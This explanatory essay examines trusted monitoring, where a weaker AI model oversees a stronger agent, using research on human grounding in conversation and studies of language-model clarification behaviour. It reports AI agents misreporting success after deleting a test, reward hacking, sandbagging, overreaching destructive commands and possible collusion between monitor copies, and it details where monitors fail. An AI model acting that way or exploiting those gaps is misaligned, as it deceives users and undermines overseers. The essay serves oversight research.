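# When a weaker AI model oversees a stronger one: common ground, communication costs and the assumptions of trusted monitoring

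## How a weaker model is used to oversee a stronger one

Trusted monitoring lets developers use an AI model whose intentions they cannot vouch for. A second model, usually a weaker one, reads the first model's output and judges whether something is wrong. Any model in this role is called a *monitor*. Developers call a model *trusted* when they are confident that it will not deliberately work against them, and *untrusted* when they lack that confidence, even if they do not suspect it of anything. The arrangement took its present form in 2023, when *AI Control*, by Greenblatt and colleagues, asked whether a weaker trusted model and a limited supply of skilled human labour are enough to stop a powerful untrusted model from subverting safety measures.

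In one real coding session, a coding agent, meaning a model that edits files and runs commands on its own, was asked to update a project's integration tests, which check whether the parts of a piece of software work together. It failed to convert one test and deleted it, then told the user in its closing summary that the tests were converted. A monitor has to catch this kind of behavior. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions and found severe misstatements of success like this one in around 2% of them.

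Suppose a trusted monitor checks that agent's changes before they enter the codebase. The agent submits a change that runs across dozens of files. The monitor, which could not have written the change itself, must let it pass, ask the agent about it or send it to a person. The deleted test accounts for only a few of the thousands of lines in the change. The agent mentioned the deletion in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers, but the summary didn't include it.

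For a single change, it would be better to have a person read the whole change instead, but there are too many changes for that to work as a general policy. Code output per engineer at the AI company Anthropic rose by 200% in a year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, and its customers reported that many proposed changes are skimmed rather than read closely. METR, an independent evaluator, faced a larger version of this problem in 2026 when it investigated a break-in by OpenAI agents, which had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help read them.

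### Why developers accept a weaker overseer

The case for using a weaker model as the overseer rests on trust rather than skill. Greenblatt and colleagues gave two reasons to trust such a model. It may have a long record of deployment and stress-testing, or it may be too weak to pursue a hidden goal coherently. Buck Shlegeris described a consequence of the second reason in his 2023 essay *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models*. If developers rule out deception by testing whether a model is capable of it, they can be less confident that a more capable model is not deceiving them.

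The same logic implies a *capability gap*, which is how much better the overseen model is than its overseer at the task. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, wants test settings for this research to use tasks that the strongest models do reasonably well and weaker models do much worse. Otherwise a developer could give the work to the trusted model and wouldn't need the stronger one. A trusted monitor therefore judges work that it couldn't do as well itself.

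Developers can avoid the capability gap by having a second copy of the strong model do the checking. *Untrusted monitoring*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, explains that the copy can keep up with convoluted work, but if one copy is scheming then so is the other, and the monitor may label bad actions as good. An OpenAI researcher wrote in *How we monitor internal coding agents* that the company mainly used its most powerful models as monitors, at that time GPT-5.4 Thinking, and also ran older models over the same material. Part of the reasoning was that the misbehaviour OpenAI saw mostly came from models obsessed with finishing the task, or appearing to finish it, rather than from long-range schemes in which two copies might collude.

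UK AISI points out that researchers distinguish trusted monitors from untrusted ones but don't yet have a way to establish that a monitor can be trusted. Even if developers are right that their monitor is fully aligned with them, it still has to understand what a stronger model has done and convey any concerns to someone who can act on them.

OpenAI researchers studied that difficulty experimentally in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained strong models on labels from weak ones, with the weak models standing in for people who will one day supervise systems smarter than themselves. UK AISI now seeks to fund research on the problem. One of the two goals in its *Our priority research areas* is to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and its *Cognitive Science* invites work on human raters and their AI assistants, all of whom know less than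 the model they judge. The problem has also drawn in people from outside machine learning. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal addressed to cognitive scientists, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues ask, "How can weaker agents supervise stronger ones?"

Much of this work is called *scalable oversight*, which has a more ambitious aim than trusted monitoring. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor et al., 2026) describes scalable oversight as the study of whether supervision can be robust enough to train superhuman systems. By contrast, it uses "oversight" to mean the ability to detect undesired behaviour, whether by auditing a model, monitoring it or investigating an incident afterwards.

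### Overseeing and directing

A weaker party can *oversee* a stronger model (judge its output) or *direct* it (set its tasks and correct it along the way). The two roles require different messages.

Oversight needs at least three parties. An untrusted model does the task, a monitor checks its output, and a person receives any alarm. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has all three, although Anthropic tuned its monitor to catch overeager agents and honest mistakes, and its main aim was to spare users a stream of permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process. The user types a request and the agent proposes an action. If the action could do real damage, a monitor running on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the output of earlier commands, and also removes the agent's own prose so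 that the agent cannot persuade the monitor. The monitor first gives a quick yes or no. It reviews the action again, reasoning at length, only if its first answer is to block. If it confirms the block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool stops the agent and turns to the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative count from OpenAI's auto-review system. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where the coding agent may act freely. The other 720 went to a reviewing agent, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the coding agent found a safer alternative, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

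In research designs, the monitor tends to give each step a suspicion score, and a high score can trigger an audit or a fresh attempt at the step. The safety of the whole arrangement therefore depends on the monitor's quality, according to *Back to Basics* (2026). The monitor usually cannot ask the agent questions, although that was one of its three choices in the example. *Interrogation Protocols for AI Control* (2026) describes the trusted model in earlier designs as a passive observer that can read the agent's actions but never address it.

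The last message, from alarm to person, can also pass through several stages. The headings of OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) list probes on a model's internal activity, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation before a human response. A later stage can discard what an earlier one flagged. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, observes in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attack transcripts but not how many of those transcripts reach a human reviewer.

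In directing, the weaker party states a goal, the stronger model turns the goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and the weaker party corrects what it does not like. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes a "goal-plan-execution gap", in which each conversion creates its own conditions for failure. In one incident Anthropic adapted from its log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (disused working copies of the code). The agent listed the copies on the shared server, wrote a pattern to match them and issued a delete command, although the user may have meant only the copies on one machine.

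Overseeing a stronger model requires understanding it, while directing one requires being understood by it, and many systems need both at once. Claude Code's monitor, for example, gives the agent some direction when it blocks an action and tells the agent to look for a safer path. When one agent delegates work to another, its instruction replaces the user's request, so the task looks fully authorised within the second agent's context. Anthropic therefore also runs its monitor at the hand-over, when it can still detect that the agent, not the user, chose the task.

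All these messages have a *communication cost*, which is the effort spent or accuracy lost because one party must make itself understood to another. Sending more text does not always reduce this cost. Anthropic's monitor did worse on the company's test set of overeager actions when it could read the agent's prose and the results of commands. It missed the fewest dangerous commands when it saw only the commands, but then it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

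### Detection and false alarms

A monitor's *detection rate* is the share of bad cases it flags, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of good cases it flags. Anthropic's monitor missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, a detection rate of 83%, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. With only 52 bad cases, the true detection rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. The quick yes-or-no step by itself misses only 6.6% of the bad actions but blocks 8.5% of the ordinary ones.

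In all monitoring, a lower threshold for suspicion raises both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. Hall and Thompson compared AI auditors at a fixed false alarm rate of 5%. The best auditor caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, where an agent cheats on the scoring of its task, and around 80% of cases of sandbagging, where an agent hides what it can do.

How far a developer should believe an alarm depends on how common bad cases are, as well as on the detection and false alarm rates. If *b* is the share of cases that are bad, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*), and the share of unflagged cases that are bad is *b*(1 − *d*) / (*b*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)). For example, if 2% of 10,000 sessions are bad, a monitor with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% would flag 160 of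 the 200 bad sessions and 490 of the 9,800 good ones, so about a quarter of its alarms would be correct. Of the 9,350 sessions it didn't flag, 40 would be bad, or about 0.4%, compared with 2% of all sessions. These figures are similar to Zhang's and Hall and Thompson's, which concern different misbehaviour, so the calculation is only an illustration.

### Six assumptions

A monitor's verdict protects people only if at least six things are true. This list is an interpretation of the arrangement, not a standard one from the literature, and the example of the deleted test illustrates roughly what each item means.

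*Evidence* is the assumption that signs of a problem are present in the monitor's input. The agent's summary contained no sign of the deletion, but the changed files and the chain of thought did contain signs of it. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four places to look for them: a model's internal activations (the intermediate values it computes), its chain of thought, its actions on the outside world and the messages that pass between agents. A monitor rarely has access to all four. Claude Code's monitor never reads the results of commands, so it cannot distinguish a job identifier that an agent looked up from one the agent made up.

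Even if the deletion is in plain view, the monitor must be able to understand it, a requirement called *comprehension*. Any model can see that a test has been deleted, but it has to know the project to see that nothing else checks the same behaviour. UK AISI raises the same worry about people, who may be unable to tell whether code will run by reading it, and who will often be unfamiliar with the code they audit.

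Another assumption is *shared meaning*, that both models and the people around them use terms the same way. It fails if the agent says a set of tests has been "converted" when one is missing, and the monitor takes the word to cover every test. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its monitor had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For instance, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code), and the monitor took this as permission for a force-push, a command that overwrites the project's history. People resolve such ambiguities by relying on common ground, what each knows and takes the other to know, and by asking when that isn't enough.

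Most of the time a monitor raises no alarm, and developers carry on. They are relying on *silence*, the assumption that the absence of an alarm is a reason for confidence. An OpenAI researcher reported that monitoring had not yet detected any real-world sabotage, but this is reassuring only to the extent that the monitor was likely to notice sabotage. OpenAI has also reported that its monitor flags everything its employees independently flag. GovAI points out that this means little if employees catch only the obvious cases.

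*Transfer* is the assumption that a monitor's accuracy in tests will hold in use and keep holding as the capability gap grows. The choice of test alone can greatly change the measured miss rate. The monitor that missed 17% of real overeager actions missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a miss rate of 7% on a later set of artificial attacks and warns against reading it as the rate in real traffic. UK AISI concluded from 25 expert interviews and a literature review that current oversight rests on foundations that are likely to erode.

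The remaining assumption, *escalation*, is that people can judge the alarms they receive. UK AISI expects that a person will eventually have to confirm any major action prompted by an automated filter. That person has to open the long change and decide whether the missing test matters. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. However, Anthropic was making the case for its own product. The testers were also clicking through routine requests in an environment that was not theirs, and no monitor warned them about the dangerous one. A warning might well have made them check more carefully, but if three in four warnings were false, as in the calculation above, they might also have learned to ignore them.

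## How people establish common ground, and what a silent reader misses

If a colleague says that the tests are converted, a listener who wonders whether that means all of them can ask, and once the colleague answers, both know what was meant. A monitor that reads the same sentence in a transcript can't ask, so it has to work out the meaning alone. Psychologists who study conversation have described in some detail how people reach this shared understanding, so we can also identify what a monitor lacks when it only reads the transcript.

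Much of this research builds on *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991). The paper compares conversation to a piano duet, which two people can play only because they already share a large stock of knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. *Grounding* is how two speakers add to that stock, by establishing that one has understood what the other said.

### How a listener accepts what a speaker says

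In one recorded exchange that Clark and Brennan discuss, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers "no". Alan had spoken the whole question in his first turn, but on their account he hadn't yet succeeded in asking it, because Barbara hadn't understood the end.

A contribution like Alan's has two phases. In the *presentation phase*, the speaker says something to a listener, assuming that if she gives strong enough evidence of understanding, he can believe that she has understood. In the *acceptance phase*, the listener gives that evidence, assuming that the speaker will notice it and conclude that she has understood. Barbara's "have a car?" is part of the acceptance phase, but it is also a small presentation of its own, which Alan accepts with "yeah". The acceptance phase for Alan's question ends only when Barbara starts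 to answer it.

When the speaker finishes, the listener may be in any of four states:

- State 0: she didn't notice that he said anything.
- State 1: she noticed, but didn't hear it correctly.
- State 2: she heard it correctly, but didn't understand what he meant.
- State 3: she understood what he meant.

A listener can be in different states for different parts of one sentence. Barbara apparently thought she was in state 3 for most of Alan's question and in state 2 for its last phrase. She repeated only that phrase, so Alan could tell where the trouble was.

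Her query was *negative evidence*, a sign that something had gone wrong. Clark and Brennan argue that people also look for *positive evidence* that they have been understood, because otherwise they would often take things as understood with little justification. In many earlier theories of language, speakers simply assume success until negative evidence appears. Positive evidence most often takes the form of an acknowledgment ("uh huh", a nod), a relevant next turn (an answer that fits the question) or continued attention. If every acknowledgment needed its own acknowledgment, a conversation could never move forward. A relevant answer avoids this because it both accepts the last contribution and starts the next one.

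A relevant next turn is not always good evidence of understanding, however. In *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems*, Traum proposes asking whether the turn would still have made sense if the partner had never spoken. A short answer to a question would not, so it is strong evidence that the speaker understood the question. A remark that would have made sense either way is weaker evidence, because someone who wasn't listening could also have made it.

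Traum found another difficulty when he tried to use the theory in a dialogue system, which has to decide what to do in the middle of a conversation. Suppose someone says "Move the boxcar to Corning" and then "and load it with oranges". This is one contribution if the partner says "ok" only at the end, but two if the partner also says "ok" in between. The system can't tell from the first sentence alone whether the contribution is complete. A monitor that scores an agent's actions one at a time has much the same problem, since an agent that deletes a test may be about to write a replacement.

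Understanding is never perfect, so people need some standard for when to stop. Clark and Brennan call it the *grounding criterion*: both parties believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Some purposes demand a high standard. Callers to British directory enquiries, for example, repeated the number back to the operator more than 70% of the time. Two people can also hold different standards in the same conversation, as when a father goes on testing whether his five-year-old has understood the rules of a game long after the child is satisfied. Similarly, in the coding example, "converted" may be clear enough for the user and the agent to get on with the job. But the monitor, which had no part in setting that standard, needs an exact account of which tests the word covers.

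According to *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986), people also follow a principle of *least collaborative effort*, in which speaker and listener minimise the work they do between them, from the start of a contribution until both accept it. Older theories had instead required the speaker to find the shortest phrase that the listener would understand. Under the newer principle, a speaker who is short of time, or who doesn't know what the listener knows, may deliberately offer a rough phrase and let the listener help finish it. Someone who reads the exchange later gets the same rough phrase but can't help finish it.

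### Experiments with abstract figures

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs tested their principle on eight pairs of Stanford students. The partners sat on opposite sides of an opaque screen, each with an identical set of twelve cards. Each card showed a tangram, an abstract figure made from seven simple shapes. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to put theirs in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times, with a new order each time, and the error rate was only 2%.

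Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth. Their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. One director first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and by the fourth round called it "the ice skater". In the first round, matchers asked for more description on 36% of the placements, and on 37% they offered a detail of their own for the director to confirm, such as "kind of standing up?" By the last round, these rates had fallen to 3% and 2%.

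The students' descriptions became shorter only partly because they had fewer cards left to tell apart. In round one, each successive position took 4.6 fewer words. In round six, each took only 0.4 fewer, although the number of remaining cards shrank in the same way. By then the pairs were mostly relying on names they had already agreed on. Earlier experiments by Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer, which Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs built on, suggest that having a listener also helps shorten descriptions, since people who described figures to a tape recorder shortened theirs less than people who had a listener.

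An outsider could probably guess which figure is "the ice skater". Other phrases from the transcripts would be much harder, such as "the one we got confused on last time", or "your monk" from a director who had always seen the figure as a machine gun. Galati and Brennan (2010) add that hedges such as "sort of" also drop out as partners settle on a term. So a reader who joins later sees shorter, more confident wording, with fewer clues to what it means.

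Tangrams are equally unfamiliar to everyone, but Ellen Isaacs and Clark (1987) studied pairs with unequal knowledge, which are closer to the case of a monitor and a stronger model. They asked people who knew New York City and people who did not to arrange pictures of its landmarks by talking about them. Partners worked out almost immediately how much the other knew. The experts then gave the novices names and descriptions, which the novices began to use. A stronger model might help a weak overseer in the same way if it could tell what the overseer didn't know. In conversation, a partner's replies reveal this, but a monitor that only reads sends no replies, so the agent has no occasion to explain itself more fully.

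Schober and Clark (1989) repeated the tangram task with an overhearer, a third person who tried to arrange the same figures by listening to the other two. In one version the overhearers listened to a tape recording, and in another they sat in the same room. They did significantly worse than the matchers in both versions, which suggests that understanding requires more than hearing the right words. The director kept talking until the matcher was satisfied and then moved on, whether or not the overhearer had found the figure.

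Silence is only part of the overhearer's handicap. In Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (1992), a director developed short descriptions of figures with one partner and then started again with another. One pair needed 54 words and six turns to place a figure in the first round, but only four words and two turns by the sixth. The short descriptions carried over when the new partner had been a silent but recognised participant in the earlier conversation, but became less efficient when the new partner had merely overheard it. The result partly reflects how much directors chose to take for granted with each partner. It suggests that speakers leave more unsaid when they have reason to think a quiet listener is following.

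### Misunderstandings in technical support

Problems like these also arise when people get help with computers by text. In *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog*, Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues (2025) studied 200 conversations from a public chat channel where volunteers helped users of Ubuntu, a free operating system. They looked for *conversational friction*, meaning disruptions caused by two people having different beliefs about what they have in common. In one case, a helper wrote "try" before a command, and the user typed "try" as part of the command. The mistake came to light seven turns later, when the user reported an error message and the helper repeated the command without the extra word. Until the user reported the error, someone reading the log would have had little reason to suspect a mistake.

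Friction appeared in 61% of the conversations. It was less common when the helper solved the problem (53%) than when the problem remained unsolved (64%), but with only 60 solved cases, that gap could easily be chance. Conversations with friction also averaged 49 turns, compared with 20 for those without, so people had more opportunities to misunderstand each other.

The researchers also counted how often one person asked for a clarification and never got it. This happened to 31% of requests in conversations that made no progress and 23% in the others. The difference fits the idea that repair takes two people, but it is weak support because the percentages come from only 36 and 75 requests. The study is better evidence that friction is common than that it makes conversations fail.

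The three people who labelled the conversations were silent readers themselves. They were computer science students who knew Linux, the family of operating systems that includes Ubuntu, and they had a language model's explanations of outdated terms. Even so, they often disagreed about where the friction was. Pairs of them scored between 44 and 66 for agreement, where 100 means that both found all the same cases, even though any overlap counted as a match. GPT-4o, the best of the models tested, had particular trouble with cases in which nobody had openly asked for clarification.

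### Constraints and costs of a medium

How people ground depends on the medium they use. Clark and Brennan list eight properties that a medium may have, which they call constraints. The two parties may share a physical environment (*copresence*), see each other (*visibility*) and communicate by speaking (*audibility*). The message may arrive at about the time the sender produces it (*cotemporality*), both parties may be able to send and receive at once (*simultaneity*), and the medium may keep their turns in order (*sequentiality*). The receiver may be able to go back over the message (*reviewability*), and the sender may be able to change it in private before sending it (*revisability*). Face-to-face conversation has only the first six properties, while letters and email have only the last two.

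When a medium lacks one of these properties, some ways of grounding cost more or become impossible. Clark and Brennan distinguish eleven costs.

| Cost | Where the effort or loss comes from | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Planning an utterance and finding the words | Speaker |
| Production | Speaking, typing or writing it | Speaker |
| Reception | Listening or reading, including any wait | Addressee |
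| Understanding | Working out what the words mean, often with context missing | Addressee |
| Start-up | Getting the other party's attention and opening the exchange | Both |
| Delay | Holding up the exchange in order to plan or revise | Both |
| Asynchrony | Losing the precise timing of replies | Both |
| Speaker change | Passing the turn from one party to the other | Both |
| Display | Pointing at things or showing them | Both |
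| Fault | Making a mistake and suffering its consequences | Both |
| Repair | Putting a mistake or misunderstanding right | Both |

People trade these costs against each other. Pauses in conversation are awkward, so speakers start before they have found the right words and correct themselves as they go. Letter writers can take as long as they need, and a misunderstanding by post is slow to fix, so it makes sense for them to get the wording right before sending.

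### The monitor as an overhearer

A monitor that only reads a transcript is in some ways like the recipient of a letter. It can reread the text, and the agent may have revised its files before submitting them. But the agent wrote its messages to the user, not to the monitor.

Several of the eleven costs almost disappear for machines. Production is the clearest case, because a model can write pages in the time a person needs to type a paragraph. Start-up costs are small, since a program can call the monitor automatically. There is no delay cost if the monitor reads a finished session, but there is one if the agent has to wait for a verdict before it acts, as it sometimes does in Claude Code. A read-only monitor also has no asynchrony or speaker change costs, but only because it never replies.

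When words are easier to produce, people tend to use more of them, which leaves the reader with more to read. Clark and Brennan observe that people use more words when they talk than when they type, and that fast typists use more than slow ones. Producing text takes a model even less effort, so there is less to keep its output short. A monitor can read a single page with very little effort, but the effort adds up over long transcripts, as METR found when it investigated the break-in by OpenAI agents.

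Formulation costs shift from the writer to the reader. A person explaining a change to a less experienced colleague words it carefully. An agent writing for the user has no reason to do this for the monitor, so the monitor must do the equivalent work, which is an understanding cost. It has to reconstruct what "the flaky test" refers to, perhaps from a remark hours earlier, and fill in what the agent and user took for granted. The capability gap adds to this cost. So does the monitor's limited view of the shared environment, which is a display cost. The agent can refer to a file it has just opened, but a monitor without access to the file sees only its name.

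Monitoring differs from conversation most in how misunderstandings arise and get repaired. In conversation, a misunderstanding hurts both parties, so both have a reason to fix it early. If the monitor interprets "converted" as covering every test, the agent won't correct it, because the agent gets no sign of how the monitor read the word. The monitor can reread the text, or it can stop the work and call a person, which is disruptive for what may be a trivial ambiguity. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined fit this pattern, because they depended on what the user had agreed to, and the user could have quickly clarified that.

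The four listener states describe how far a listener has got with an utterance, but they also apply reasonably well to a deleted test. Among thousands of changed lines, the monitor may not notice the deletion at all (state 0). It may notice that a test file changed but not how (state 1), or see that the test is gone but not understand what that means for the project (state 2). A person in state 2 usually knows it and says so, as Barbara did. A monitor gives a verdict or a score in any of these states, so a developer who sees only that output can't tell whether the monitor approved the deletion or missed it.

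The assumption of silence works between people, who take a listener to have understood if she lets the speaker carry on, because the speaker has other evidence that she is following, such as her attention or her fitting replies. When a monitor lets an agent continue, the agent usually does what it would have done without a monitor, so by Traum's test the agent's continuing is not evidence that the monitor has understood. A monitor could give positive evidence by describing the change in its own words, for example by listing the tests the agent converted and those it removed. A person or a simple program could then compare the list with the files.

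A developer could also let the monitor ask questions, which would restore part of the acceptance phase but add some delay. It would also give the agent a chance to persuade the monitor to approve its actions, which Anthropic tries to prevent by hiding the agent's prose from its monitor. And a monitor that can ask questions may not always do so. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs note that listeners often let things pass, or even pretend to understand, because a question may offend the speaker, expose their own ignorance or hold up the conversation. A monitor has no reputation to protect, but it may also let things pass if its developer tunes it to interrupt as rarely as possible.

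### Where the comparison is weak

Grounding theory describes people who want to understand each other. An untrusted model may not share that aim, and then even many questions and answers could leave the monitor wrongly believing it has understood (a later section covers this case). Even when everyone is honest, grounding establishes what a speaker meant, while a monitor needs to know what the agent did. A listener in state 3 who understood the agent's summary perfectly would still believe that all the tests were converted. In that case the monitor would learn more from the changed files than from any amount of conversation.

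A model can also reread a transcript easily, whereas Schober and Clark's overhearers were people following a stream of speech. It can look up unfamiliar terms and compare each statement with the code. Rereading should help a great deal with states 0 and 1, where the listener has missed or garbled something. It helps less in state 2, because rereading an ambiguous word doesn't show which meaning was intended. Other evidence usually settles that, so how much a monitor suffers from being an overhearer depends on how much it can look up. Coding is a favourable case because the monitor can inspect the files. A stronger model's advice on strategy would be harder to check this way.

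Seeing more of the conversation doesn't always help an overhearer either, as Anthropic found when it let its monitor read the agent's prose and the results of commands. Grounding theory alone would not predict this, but it is less surprising if the agent wrote its prose to justify the action.

Some psychologists doubt that people track common ground as carefully as Clark and his colleagues suppose. Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod argued in 2004 that partners in a conversation come to use the same words and sentence patterns largely automatically, because each primes the other, and that this *interactive alignment* also leads them to understand the situation in similar ways. On their view, people reason explicitly about what a partner knows mainly when alignment breaks down. Others attribute the effects of common ground to ordinary memory, since a partner's presence reminds the speaker of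 whatever they associate with that person. Galati and Brennan describe an especially simple "one-bit" model, in which a speaker tracks only whether the listener has heard something before.

There is also evidence that people are more self-centred than the theory implies. Dale Barr and Boaz Keysar (2002) had listeners settle on names for objects with one speaker, then brought in a new speaker who used the same names. The listeners had not agreed on those names with the new speaker, so they should have hesitated if they tied each name to a particular partner. Their eye movements showed that they found the objects about as quickly as before. This suggests that a monitor that reads a session from the beginning could learn the names without having helped to choose them.

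In the egocentric account proposed by Paula Brown and Gary Dell, speakers first plan for a generic listener, relying heavily on what they themselves know, and adapt to the actual listener only later, usually when they correct themselves. If that is right, first attempts will often be unsuited to the listener, and speakers depend even more on a puzzled look or a question to show them what to correct. A monitor that can't reply would then get the agent's first attempt, written for someone else, and none of the corrections that its confusion might have prompted.

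## How well language models establish common ground

People reach a shared understanding by asking, confirming and correcting. A monitor could do the same if developers let it question the agent it oversees, and if language models ask, confirm and correct when they have the chance. Researchers have tested whether models do this in conversations with people and in cooperative games between pairs of models.

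Many of these studies count *grounding acts*, such as asking what someone meant, following up with a question or acknowledging that one has understood. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) compared people's turns in recorded conversations with those OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced in simulations of the same conversations. In chats between teachers and students, GPT-3.5 asked for clarification 85% less often than people did. Its grounding acts also rarely came at the same points in the conversation as people's.

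*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) later found a similar gap in real use. It analysed WildChat and Bing Chat, two collections of conversations with OpenAI models. Users clarified something in 6% of their turns, and the models did so in 2% of theirs. Users also asked about 16 times as many follow-up questions. The models tended to answer at length instead, and 45% of their turns contained more than the user had asked for.

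For comparison, the researchers used conversations in which people played the assistant. These human assistants also asked for clarification in only 2% of turns, so the models didn't ask less often in absolute terms, but the models' users had more to clear up. However, the human assistants mostly handled simple bookings, while people bring chatbots much vaguer requests, so we can't tell from the logs how often a person would have asked in the model's place.

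Misunderstandings also tended to cluster. In WildChat, 12% of users' opening messages corrected or restated something. After one such message, the next had a 30% chance of doing the same. This may be partly because hard requests stay hard, but it also fits the idea that an early misunderstanding makes later ones more likely.

Shaikh and colleagues then built a benchmark, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening requests. Some are too unclear to answer well without asking a question first ("I need to remove a heart"), and the rest are clear. The models tested, which included GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama 3.1, handled 96% of the clear requests correctly but asked the right kind of question for only 2% of the unclear ones. The requests were labelled by a model that forecasts how users will react. Its forecasts are only somewhat better than chance, so some of the requests may be less ambiguous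 than the benchmark assumes. Still, when the researchers used the forecasts to tell a small Llama model when to ask, it scored 54% overall, twice as much as any model without that help. This suggests that these models could ask questions but didn't do so by default.

The deficit here is in speaking, and it weakens the assumption of silence, because going ahead without asking a question is weak evidence that a model has understood. A developer could probably fix part of the problem by instructing a monitor to ask questions, but the monitor would still have to recognise when it needed to ask.

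### When people feel understood

Assistants now ask clarifying questions more often, and *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines a side effect of this. In the study, 180 people used a chat assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then saw three answers, each to a different problem, and two of the three broke a requirement stated in the instructions. For example, an answer might recommend a lock that people could install themselves, as they wanted, but that would arrive in two weeks when the deadline was one.

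People who had answered questions felt better understood, but they checked the assistant's answers less carefully. They spent an average of 55 seconds reading an answer, compared with 81 seconds in the other group, and accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39%. They also accepted more of the correct answers (76% against 61%), so they had become less critical in general. Their stated trust in the assistant was no higher, so a survey about trust would not have shown the change.

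People who had answered questions accepted 60% of the answers with a fault close to the topic of a question and 43% of those with a fault elsewhere. However, the experiment can't fully separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting what one wanted. When the assistant had asked, its answer matched the person's preference, and when it hadn't, the researchers picked an option at random. Someone who dislikes an option has a reason to look at it again, and may then notice the fault.

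In trusted monitoring, this matters for escalation. Suppose a monitor asks an engineer whether the user wanted old tests removed, then reports that the change is fine. The engineer may check that report less carefully because the monitor asked a sensible question, even though the question is not evidence that the rest of the report is right. The same might happen to a monitor that questions an agent, but Zheng and colleagues studied only people.

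### Models in the matching task

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, repeated Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's tangram experiment using pictures of baskets, with a model as director, matcher or both. Susan Brennan, who wrote *Grounding in Communication* with Clark, is a co-author. The director saw twelve pictures in a set order and described them by text chat. The matcher had the same twelve plus four extras and had to put the right ones in order. Each of the 89 pairs played four rounds with the same baskets. The model was GPT-5.2, with reasoning turned off so that it would reply quickly.

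| Director and matcher | Pairs | Accuracy | Words exchanged | Length of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person and person | 32 | Rose from 80% to over 90% | Fell by about 75 a round | Short, and became shorter |
| Person and model | 22 | Lowest at the start, no reliable change | Highest of all, no reliable fall | Became shorter |
| Model and person | 17 | Began at 85%, fell by about 15 points a round | About twice as many as two people at first, no reliable fall | Long, fell after the first round |
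| Model and model | 18 | Fell from 92% to 77% | About three times as many as two people at first, no fall | Long, and stayed long |

Two people would settle on a name such as "scary rodent" for a basket and keep it. When one model directed another, the director used long descriptions throughout, and the matcher often repeated them in full before placing a basket, where a person would write "got it". Repeating a description shows that the listener received the words (at least state 2 in Clark and Brennan's terms), but not that it connected them with the right object. The matcher sometimes asked for confirmation, got a suitable answer and still placed the wrong basket. Similarly, a monitor that describes a change in its own words may not have understood it.

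The model had trouble both as speaker and as listener. When it directed a person, it kept adding new wording to descriptions that had already worked. Some people tried asking it questions and then gave up. When a person directed it, the pair needed far more words and turns than two people did.

It is less clear how much of this is a failure of grounding. In later rounds the directing model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, which lowers accuracy even if the matcher understands every word. Long descriptions don't prove that common ground is missing either, because people shorten theirs to save effort, and a model has little need to do that. The lack of reasoning may also explain much of the decline in accuracy. In small follow-up tests with reasoning turned on, two copies of GPT-5.2 stayed between 83% and 100% in every round. Zeng and colleagues saw no sign of common ground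 there either, because accuracy didn't rise steadily, but a pair that starts with one mistake in twelve has hardly any room to improve.

Pairs of different models did worse. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro ended at 50% whichever one directed, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 got between 8% and 63% in the last round. The researchers ran each of these pairings at most twice, so the figures are rough. If they hold up, a trusted monitor may often fail to share meanings with the agent it reads, because the two are often different models.

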